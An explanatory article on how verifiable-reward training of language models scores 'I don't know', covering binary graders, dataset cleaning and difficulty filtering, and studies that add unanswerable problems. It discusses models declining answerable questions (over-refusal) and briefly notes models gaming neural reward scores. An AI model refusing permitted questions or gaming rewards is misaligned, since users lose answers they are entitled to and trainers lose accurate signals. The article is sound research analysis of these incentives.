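# How the design of verifiable-reward training leaves language models nothing to gain by declining to answer

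## What a declined answer earns in verifiable-reward training

Verifiable-reward training is a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, the program gives a reward for each attempt that passes, and an optimisation algorithm makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. Most researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a family of open language models. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that returns a fixed reward for a right answer and zero for anything else.

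The method suits mathematics, programming and logic, where answers are easy to check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, also argues for fixed rules because, in large training runs, models tend to find ways to raise a neural reward model's score without doing the task better.

How a checking program should score "I don't know" is less obvious than how it should score a right or wrong answer. Most pipelines give that response the same reward as a wrong answer, and some give it less.

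### One problem, from prompt to update

In one contest problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 to n on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The fraction means that the count of remaining numbers is a multiple of 17, and the average puts n close to 70, so 68 numbers remain and n is 69. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415 and the remaining 68 add up to 2,408, so the erased number is 7. A training set stores the problem with the reference answer "7".

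*ReSyn* (2026) describes a round of training in four steps: draw a problem, have the model generate several solutions, have a verifier mark each one 1 or 0, and update the model. For the blackboard problem, the prompt would also tell the model to put its final answer in a box, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, so that a program can find it. Suppose the model writes eight responses. Two end in a boxed 7, five end in other numbers, and one ends in "I don't know" after a page of work.

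The eight responses go to the grader, the program that extracts an answer from each response and assigns its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a grader only a few lines long. It searches for boxed text or, if there is none, a line that starts with "final answer" or "answer". It returns 1 if the text matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so a response with no number gets the same 0 as one with a wrong number. The eight responses therefore receive two 1s and six 0s.

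A common algorithm for the last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeek-Math model, and which gives each response i in a group of G responses to the same problem a group-relative advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where r is the reward, so that responses above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. In the blackboard group each correct response gets +1.73. The five wrong numbers and the "I don't know" get −0.58 apiece.

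Someone made a decision at every point along this path:

- which problems to include, and whether each must have a stored answer
- whether to drop problems that the model finds too hard or too easy
- whether the prompt permits "I don't know", and in what form
- what text the grader extracts, and what it accepts as a match
- how much each outcome pays, including any bonus for tidy formatting
- how the algorithm scales the rewards, and what it does with a group in which no response is right

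Designers of verifiable-reward training mostly make their choices for reasons unrelated to abstention. *Tulu 3*, for example, covered only mathematics and precise instruction-following because these are fairly simple to verify, and left harder verifiers for later.

### Ways of not answering, and problems that call for it

An abstention is a response that explicitly declines to answer, such as a boxed "I don't know" on the blackboard problem. A hedged answer gives an answer along with stated doubt, a confidence figure or alternatives, such as "probably 7, about 60% sure" or "7 or 37". Unlike an abstention, a hedged answer usually gives the grader something to match. If the grader extracts the 7, the response earns the full point, and the 60% has no effect on the reward.

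A problem is unanswerable when missing, ambiguous or contradictory information leaves it without a determinate answer. Removing the words "from 1" from the blackboard problem makes it unanswerable, because the numbers then need only be consecutive and positive. The numbers 1 to 69 with 7 erased still fit, but so do 27 to 44 with 37 erased. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) use this deletion as the opening illustration in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. A model trained with ordinary verifiable rewards assumed, without justification, that there were eighteen numbers on the board, and gave 37 as its boxed answer.

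A never-solved problem has an answer, but the model found it in none of its sampled attempts. For example, 32 dominoes can cover a chessboard in 12,988,816 ways. A grader can check that answer instantly, but a small model working without code may well miss it in all eight attempts. Whether a problem counts as never solved depends on the model and the number of attempts as well as the problem itself. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will still fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so a never-solved problem isn't necessarily beyond the model's ability.

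"I don't know" is a good response to both the altered blackboard problem and the domino question, but for different reasons. The first lacks a premise that no amount of skill can recover, whereas a better model ought to answer the second. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work for conflating these cases. They give the model separate tags, each with its own reward, for problems that contradict themselves and problems that exceed its capacity.

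Song and colleagues mix unanswerable problems into the training set and give a reward of 1 for answering them with a boxed "I don't know". A refusal on an answerable problem still gets 0, the same as a wrong number. The model therefore gains a reason to look for missing premises, but no reason to decline an answerable problem like the domino question. If it did start declining such questions, that would have to come from generalisation. Conversely, in ablations by Peng and colleagues, models learned to detect unsolvable problems only when the training data contained some.

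### The payoff comparison

Let q be the chance that a guess is right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess earns q on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever q is above zero. With q = 0.1, ten guesses produce one correct answer and nine errors on average. They earn one point, while ten abstentions earn none, because the nine errors carry no penalty.

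Changing the two values of a binary reward does not remove the advantage of guessing over abstaining. *F-GRPO* (2026) writes this reward in general form, with one value for correct responses (typically 1) and a lower value for all others (0 or −1). If these values are R_c and R_w, an abstention earns R_w, and a guess with probability q of being correct earns R_w + q(R_c − R_w) on average. The guess leads by q(R_c − R_w), which is positive whenever q is. A reward of −1 for wrong answers therefore does not deter guessing if abstentions also receive −1. At q = 0.1, with a reward of 1 for correct answers, a guess averages −0.8, while an abstention always earns −1.

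Published pipelines contain at least three conditions that people often group together as "no reward for abstaining", and they need different fixes.

Abstaining often earns the same reward as a wrong answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open reproduction of large-scale reasoning training, gives a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a binary scheme as a point of comparison, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and notes that the update then "conflates hallucination with abstention".

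An abstention can also earn less than a wrong answer, sometimes by design. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards declining on unanswerable problems, but to keep the model from declining too often, it gives −1 for a boxed "I don't know" on an answerable problem, where a wrong answer gets no penalty. Probably more often, the lower reward is a side effect of formatting rules. *LIMR* (2025) gives −0.5 for a wrong but well-formatted answer and −1 for a formatting error, and a refusal in ordinary prose would presumably count as a formatting error. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) adds 0.1 for any response with a properly boxed answer, so a boxed wrong answer scores 0.1 more than a refusal in plain prose.

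[Correction to the paragraph above: the garbled sentence beginning "More often, I suspect" should read "Elsewhere the deficit is a side effect of formatting rules."]

Other pipelines give the model no way to express an abstention. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model on science and mathematics questions, grades multiple-choice items by matching option labels, so no label expresses doubt unless the question offers "cannot be determined" as an option. The code task in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) doesn't allow abstention either, because the model must either call a program correct or call it buggy and supply an input that breaks it.

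| Reward scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstention | Average for a guess at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *TruthRL*, binary version | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| *LIMR*, refusal in plain prose | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.35 |
| *Abstain-R1*, answerable problems | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |

If declining and answering wrongly earn the same reward, a designer can break the tie by adding a third reward value. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. If declining earns less than a wrong answer because of formatting, the designer needs to add a recognised format for declining. If the answer format has no room for "I don't know", new reward values have no effect until both the prompt and the grader allow that response.

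### The argument from binary grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison in a general account of why models confidently state falsehoods. Their analogy is a student taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. OpenAI's plain-language companion, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where any date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none.

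Formally, a grader is binary if it gives every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. The test-taker knows this but does not know which responses earn a 1. Whatever it believes about that, abstaining never maximizes its expected score, because every grader it considers possible gives a 1 to some response that is not an abstention. There are finitely many plausible responses, so at least one has a positive chance of earning a 1 and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining.

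This argument depends on the premise that some response earns the point. If a grader accepts no response to an unanswerable problem, every response earns 0, so the grading favors neither guessing nor abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". This can have a large effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports 24% accuracy for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which puts o4-mini ahead. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% because it abstained on about half.

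The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on how this affects a developer's choices. Models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, a score that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

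This is mainly evidence about evaluation. Kalai and colleagues connect it to training by observing that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind, but this connection, though plausible, is indirect. Mohamadi and colleagues connect it directly by pointing out that the usual verifiable reward is itself a binary grader, so during training a guess never scores lower than an abstention.

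Even so, this result describes the best response for a test-taker who knows the scoring rule, and a training run may not reach it. The objective in *Tulu 3*, for instance, also penalizes drift from the starting model, which could preserve some of that model's abstentions where q is tiny. Each update also uses only the responses the model sampled, on the problems the designer kept.

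## Choosing the problems: training sets in which every question has an answer

A program can check an answer only against something its designers stored beforehand, so each problem in a verifiable-reward training set has a reference answer. The people who build these sets remove problems that can't have one, such as proofs, open-ended questions and problems with a missing figure. As a result, "I don't know" is never the correct answer to a problem in the set, even if nobody intended that.

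Cleaning choices also spread from one training set to the next, because the sets share many problems. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examines sixteen open mathematics sets released between late 2024 and late 2025, which hold about 1.67 million items but only 1.2 million distinct problem texts. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces 1.45 million training problems back to 20 original sources and finds that most sets are variants of a few shared ones. It also proposes a quality score that gives credit for unambiguous answers and for problems that a model learns to solve, but not for teaching a model to recognise a bad question.

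### How builders clean a set

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, turns every answer into an integer. Programs often misread formulas and then assign wrong rewards, so a language model rewrites problems whose answers are expressions. In the paper's example, the original task is to find the smallest possible x when x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the answer is given as 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem adds that this answer has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and the task becomes finding k + m + n, which is 19. The released set has about 17,000 problems, each with an integer answer.

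The example gives the wrong expression for the smallest x. Completing the square gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2, which happens to have the same sum. The rewritten problem also doesn't ask for the root in its simplest form, so strictly it has no single answer: 11 − 3√8 and 11 − √72 fit the description equally well, with sums of 22 and 84. A model gets the reward by assuming the usual convention, which is harmless enough here. But a model that noticed the ambiguity and declined to answer would get −1, the same as for a wrong number.

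Other builders mostly filter problems instead of rewriting them. For DeepScaleR, a widely reused set, Luo, Tan and colleagues collected problems from American and international competitions and used a language model to extract some of the answers from official solutions. They then dropped every problem that SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, could not evaluate, because judging those with a language model might slow training and add noise to the rewards. About 40,000 problem-answer pairs remained.

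Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, give the most explicit criteria. Each problem must be open-ended and have a single closed-form answer (a number or formula) that a program can verify. They started with 643,374 problems and ended with 251,122. Their filters flagged about 117,000 multiple-choice problems, 88,000 with several parts and 40,500 that asked for proofs, with some overlap. They objected to multiple choice because a model has a 25–50% chance of guessing the right option without sound reasoning, and they rewrote 47,010 of these problems as open questions. The rewriting makes a guess less likely to succeed, but it doesn't change the rewards for answering correctly, answering wrongly or declining to answer.

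To make sure problems were solvable, Albalak and colleagues removed those with hyperlinks, since the link might contain something the model needs. For most of their sources, they also kept a problem only if one of two Llama models reproduced the stored answer at least once. This test discards very hard problems along with faulty ones. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) uses a stricter test, keeping a problem only if DeepSeek-R1's majority answer over up to eight attempts matches the stored one. A problem with a missing premise could pass only if DeepSeek-R1 usually filled the gap the way the source did.

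The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a set of about 105,000 mathematics problems left after initial cleaning. The team then removed problems that the model always or never solved in 16 attempts, and asked human evaluators to review a few hundred of the rest. The evaluators found several with incomplete statements. One reads, in full, "Which number is greater than 0.7". Another asks into how many parts five spherical surfaces can divide space, without saying that it wants the maximum (30).

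All of these problems had passed the difficulty test, so the model had matched the stored answer to each at least once. The Skywork team suggests this happened because the model had trained on similar problems or because the answers were easy to guess. The team then had two language models cast 32 votes on each problem and removed one or two thousand problems. But a problem needed only 9 favourable votes to stay, so one judged defective in 23 votes could remain in the set. A model gets the reward on such a problem if it makes the expected assumption, and 0 if it says something is missing. Imperfect cleaning can therefore be worse for abstention than perfect cleaning, because training on the remaining defective problems rewards the model for ignoring the defect.

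*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, makes refusal questions from submissions that failed its quality control because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. To pass, a model has to point out that the question has no well-defined answer as written. A specific answer counts as wrong, and so does a refusal that does not engage with the mathematics.

### What training on a clean set leaves open

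Every problem in a set like DeepScaleR has an answer that a model might guess correctly. Under binary rewards, a model therefore loses nothing by never declining to answer.

The set also provides no information about how a model handles defective questions. Suppose two models do equally well on every problem in it, but when "from 1" is deleted from the blackboard problem, one notices the gap and the other assumes there are eighteen numbers. They earn identical rewards in training because the set contains no defective problems. Training can therefore affect a model's behaviour on such problems only through generalisation, and the direction of the effect has to be found by experiment.

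### The Hallucination Tax experiment

Song and colleagues ran that experiment on four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each on DeepScaleR with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares a response's reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same problem. Training ran for 200 steps of 1,024 responses, or about five passes through the data. Every question ended with an instruction to box "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the models had a recognised way to decline.

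Before ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions in UMWP, a collection of unanswerable word problems labelled by people. After training, it declined 8%. The other models also declined less often, and some refusal rates fell by more than 80% in relative terms. Averaged over three unanswerable test sets, the models began with refusal rates of 20% or less, so training mostly eliminated a behaviour that was already rare.

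The payoff argument predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the payoff's effect, because no run used the same answerable problems with some reward for declining. The models may have stopped declining because declining earned nothing, because thousands of rewarded examples made them more likely to end any problem with a number, or both.

To restore refusals, Song and colleagues built a set called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways:

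- deleting key information, as when a sponsored run pays double for each successive kilometre but the problem no longer gives the length of the race
- making key information ambiguous, so that 20 white pebbles become "more than 20"
- adding an unrealistic condition, such as a machine that produces 30 cans every 0 minutes
- asking about something unrelated, such as Johnson's marbles when only Brittany, Alex and Jamy have any
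- deleting the question, so that a problem about a sister's age ends with "How?"

The model could choose the type of edit or refuse to make one. Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. It is hard to decide whether an olympiad problem is unanswerable, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Faulty edits matter in training because some leave the problem answerable, and a model then gets 0 for solving it and 1 for declining.

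Replacing 10% of the training problems with SUM problems had a large effect on three of the four models. The table gives Song and colleagues' results after ordinary training and after training with the replacement. SelfAware contains factual questions, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and AMC23 contains 40 competition problems.

| Model | UMWP, refusals | SelfAware, refusals | SUM test, refusals | GSM8K, accuracy | AMC23, accuracy |
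|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

The UMWP column is the most persuasive because people labelled its questions. The models trained only on o3-mini's edits and might have learned just to recognize those, but three models still declined about 80% of the UMWP questions.

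The losses in accuracy are harder to interpret. On MATH-500, a broader set of 500 competition problems, the three Qwen models lost nothing and Llama lost 0.03. The largest loss, 0.10 on AMC23, amounts to four problems. It occurred in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had barely learned to decline mathematical questions, so excessive caution probably doesn't explain it. The cause might be the smaller number of ordinary training problems, or variation between runs.

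Song and colleagues also tried replacing 1%, 30% and 50% of the problems with unanswerable ones. Replacing 1% had little effect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average refusal rate, which had barely changed at 10%, rose to about 0.9 at 30%. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems had fallen from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 at every proportion.

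The remedy changes both the problems and the reward, and neither change would do much alone. If the researchers had added SUM problems but kept an ordinary grader, every response to those problems would have earned 0, and training would have had nothing to reinforce. The new reward applies only to unanswerable problems, so declining would still have earned 0 everywhere if they had kept the original problems. The experiment shows that the combination works on defective questions, but it doesn't test what a reward for declining would do on sound problems that are too hard for the model.

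### When declining pays in a mixed set

The incentive in such a mixed set is easy to work out. Let u be the probability, given everything the model can tell from the text, that a problem is unanswerable. Let q be its chance of answering correctly if the problem is sound. Under Song and colleagues' reward, declining earns 1 on an unanswerable problem and 0 on a sound one, so it earns u on average. Answering earns something only if the problem is sound and the answer is right, which gives (1 − u)q. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward when

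u > (1 − u)q, or equivalently u > q / (1 + q).

If the model would certainly solve a sound version of the problem, it should decline only when the probability of a defect is above one half. That threshold falls to one third if the model has a 50% chance of solving a sound version (q = 0.5), and to about 9% if it has a 10% chance (q = 0.1).

Guessing is always the better choice only when u is exactly 0, as it is when a model assigns no probability to something being missing from the domino question. Models rarely rule out a defect completely, and when q is close to 0, even a small probability of one makes declining the better choice. The reward may therefore produce some refusals on problems that are merely too hard, because the model can't rule out that they are defective. Those refusals would be an unreliable sign that the model doesn't know the answer, since they would depend on how likely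 the problem seemed to be defective as well as on how likely the model was to fail.

The rule also helps explain why the mixing ratio matters. For a model that cannot tell defective problems from sound ones, u is just the share of unanswerable problems in the set. If that share is 10%, declining everything earns more reward than answering everything only when the model solves fewer than 11% of the sound problems. The threshold rises to 43% when the share is 30%, and to 100% when it is half. Llama's accuracy without SUM data was 36%, below the 43% threshold, which may be why it fell so much at the higher ratios. Llama hadn't stopped answering, though, and the steady accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that a model that can tell the two kinds of problem apart loses little accuracy when more defective ones are added. Replacing half the data also halves the number of sound problems to learn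 from, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the change in incentives.

### Did the models decline too much?

A refusal rate on unanswerable questions is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on answerable ones, because a model that declined everything would score 1.00 on all three unanswerable sets. In mathematics, accuracy puts an upper bound on the refusal rate for answerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still got 85% of GSM8K right, so it can't have declined more than 15%. But Song and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining questions it declined and how many it answered wrongly.

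For factual questions there is no such limit. The SelfAware test used only the benchmark's 1,032 unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and left out its 2,337 answerable ones, which were chosen to resemble them. Song and colleagues take the rise to 0.99 as evidence that the models were reasoning about the limits of their knowledge and had not just learned surface cues. But a model that now declined nearly all factual questions would have scored the same. The SelfAware questions also seem easy to decline. In a separate evaluation, *Abstain-R1* reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct declined 82.3% of them but only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in a more varied test.

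*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to refuse unanswerable questions as straightforward and reports no harm to performance on other tasks. Its training data came from sources such as TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and FineWeb, a collection of web text, so the result doesn't establish how SUM training affected answers to factual questions.

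### Paying the model to name what is missing

*Abstain-R1* also trains its model on SUM problems, but a refusal alone doesn't earn the full reward. If the task is to find x² + y but y is never defined, the model should decline and then point out that y is missing. A boxed "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem earns 0.3. The remaining 0.7 depends on a small verifier model, which compares the explanation with a reference. A separate format reward doesn't affect whether the model declines, because a refusal and an answer both get it if properly boxed.

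Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was first trained to imitate 4,600 worked examples from several fields, some of which ended in refusals with explanations. It then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable. On a test of roughly 2,900 questions from eight fields, its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share on which it both declined and correctly explained why rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52.2% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained why on 46.5%.

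Some of this ability was present before training. When the researchers put five examples in the untrained 3B model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, its refusal rate rose to 59.2%. Song and colleagues saw a similar sign in their instruction-tuned models, which learned quickly and often levelled off within 50 steps. Both results suggest that mixed training largely gets models to use a skill they already have, though reinforcement learning still raised the 3B model's refusal rate about nine points higher than the examples did.

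*Abstain-R1* also measures refusals of answerable questions, which the SelfAware test does not. On multiple-choice questions drawn from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, refusals rose from 35.8% to 60.6% for unanswerable questions and from 8.6% to 12.0% for answerable ones, while accuracy barely changed. So refusal training in mathematics can carry over to factual questions without making a model decline everything, at least with this reward and a first training stage that included other fields.

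The effect on accuracy depends on the baseline. Training raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, and *Abstain-R1* concludes that it preserved performance. But a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%. That version declined only 0.5% of answerable questions, compared with 20.4% for the full model, though it also declined only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. Comparing the two trained versions gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to refusals, about ten points.

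The −1 for declining an answerable problem is there to limit such refusals. The researchers compared it with a smaller penalty and with none:

| Reward for declining an answerable problem | Accuracy, answerable | Refusals, answerable | Refusals, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without a penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it could have tried. A penalty of 0.5 prevented most of these refusals, and doubling it made little further difference to accuracy.

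The penalty changes the rule for declining. If declining an unanswerable problem earns a on average, somewhere between 0.3 and 1 depending on the explanation, then declining earns ua − (1 − u) overall. Answering still earns (1 − u)q. The model should decline when

u > (1 + q) / (1 + q + a).

| Chance q of solving the problem if it is sound | SUM reward: decline if u exceeds | *Abstain-R1*, explanation accepted | *Abstain-R1*, explanation rejected |
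|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 52% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 66% | 86% |

Even a model with no chance of solving a problem should now decline only if the problem is probably defective. In practice that probability must be higher still, because the verifier is strict. In a sample of 174 explanations for SUM problems, o4-mini, a stronger judge, accepted 153, and the verifier rejected 94 of those.

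Despite this, the trained model declined a fifth of the answerable test questions. Much of that seems to come from the imitation stage, after which the rate was already 17.3%. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so the penalty never applied directly in the other fields. *Abstain-R1* reports fewer mistaken refusals in mathematics.

The penalty also applies when the model honestly declines a question that is sound but too hard for it, like the domino problem. The evaluation also counts these refusals as errors, though many of them may be sensible. The full model answered about 20 percentage points fewer of the answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable data, and got about 10 points fewer right. This suggests that around half of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers, though the estimate is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

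## Filtering by difficulty: discarding problems the model never solves

Before reinforcement learning starts, many teams have the model attempt every problem several times and discard those it never solves. A sound problem that is too hard for the model, like the domino question, may therefore never be used in training.

*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a training guide from the company Motif Technologies, sets out the usual procedure:

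1. Take a problem with a stored answer.
2. Have the model write several solutions, in this case five, using the version saved just before reinforcement learning.
3. Grade them and compute the pass rate, the share that is correct.
4. Keep the problem if its pass rate falls inside a chosen band.

The filter keeps a mathematics problem if the model solves it in one to four of five attempts, a success rate above 0 and up to 0.8. It keeps an instruction-following problem if the model succeeds only once or twice, a rate of up to 0.4.

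The lower limit exists mainly because of how group-relative advantages are calculated. If all the responses to a problem earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The model still has to generate those responses, and generation takes more compute than any other part of training. Dynamic sampling discards such groups during training, but only after the model has generated them, so the Motif team chose to filter problems beforehand.

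Teams also suspect that the problems the model never solves are flawed. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which trains a research agent, describes these tasks as "too hard or unsolvable" and discards both kinds together.

### Bands in recent recipes

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, filtered most of their questions using 16 attempts by a first model and 8 by a stronger second one. They point out that one success is enough to clear the lower limit on the pass rate, so the filter often needs fewer attempts. They used a different filter for web-search questions, with only an upper limit, so questions that were never solved could stay.

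Researchers use similar filters when building data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with problems that a small model had failed in all four attempts, then dropped those that a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, failed in all five of its attempts, calling them over-difficult or ambiguous. This second step cut the set from 815,300 problems to 459,600. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two teacher models attempt software issues and kept only the issues with both successes and failures.

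| Recipe | Model making the attempts | Attempts | Pass rates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, mathematics | the model to be trained | 5 | above 0, up to 0.8 |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, instruction following | the model to be trained | 5 | above 0, up to 0.4 |
| Deng and colleagues, first model | the model to be trained | 16 | 1/16 to 15/16 |
| Deng and colleagues, second model | the model to be trained | 8 | 1/8 to 6/8 |
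| Gao and colleagues (fine-tuning) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 | above 0 |
| *SWE-Master* (fine-tuning) | MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 | 3 to 12 | above 0, below 1 |

Problems that nobody solved are hard to include in fine-tuning data, because they have no correct solution for the model to imitate. A developer could write refusals for it to imitate instead, but a training set made only of verified solutions contains no examples of declining to answer.

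Dropping never-solved problems is common but not universal. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, describes keeping mathematics and science problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved, provided that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve them. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples tasks evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80% and pairs each with a model solution. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) removes problems with a 100% pass rate, then moves from easier problems to harder ones during training.

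### How often the filter drops a problem the model can solve

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts, and the filter drops the problem, with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.05 this is 66% for 8 attempts and 44% for 16.

| True success rate p | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 85% | 48% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 44% | 2% |
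| 10% | 59% | 43% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

With five attempts per problem, the filter discards a third of the problems that the model solves one time in five. To discard less than 5% of the problems that the model solves one time in twenty, a team would need 59 attempts per problem.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how unstable such labels are, using a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 1,023 competition problems. One group of 218 hard problems had produced no reward in at least one of five training runs. When the researchers later sampled 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

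They also estimated how closely two independent rounds of testing would agree on which problems have a pass rate of 10% or less. With 8 attempts per problem, only 63% of the problems labelled hard in either round would be labelled hard in both. The overlap rises to 73% with 16 attempts, and they project that reaching 90% would take 242 attempts. These figures depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they would differ for another model or data set.

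A model can fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. With another 128 attempts at each, the model solved 19.0% of them. With the same number of attempts and hints from a smaller model trained to suggest ideas, it solved 39.2%.

### What the discarded pile contains

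A problem can have a pass rate of zero for different reasons. It may be sound but hard, or it may be malformed, with a missing figure or an ambiguous question. In other cases the question is fine, but the stored answer is wrong or the grader rejects correct responses.

The most detailed evidence on the mixture comes from software. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models checked each test for requirements found in neither the report nor the code. A suspected fault counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the report.

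In a sample of 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at 77 of them. An audit found tests that reject correct fixes in 57 of those 77 (74%), compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Language models judged which alternative fixes were correct, but labels by human annotators from another project show the same pattern, at 61% and 21%. In one task, adding one sentence to the bug report raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

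That repair also shows how the categories overlap. If a test requires something the report omits, you could call the test too strict or the report incomplete.

The 74% probably doesn't apply to mathematics, where the question usually determines the answer. But graders there also reject correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, mostly differing in language, formatting or notation. If a model always writes its answer in a form the grader can't match, it will fail every attempt at a problem it can solve.

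Few teams look inside the pile before discarding it. An exception is Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, who trained models on physics olympiad problems with diagrams. They ran 72 attempts per problem, enough to make chance failures rare at success rates of 5% or more. They took a pass rate of zero to mean either a hard problem or a malformed one, and passed these problems to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did three things:

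- checked that the question matched its image
- checked that the question was complete, including physical conditions and numerical values
- rewrote ambiguous descriptions

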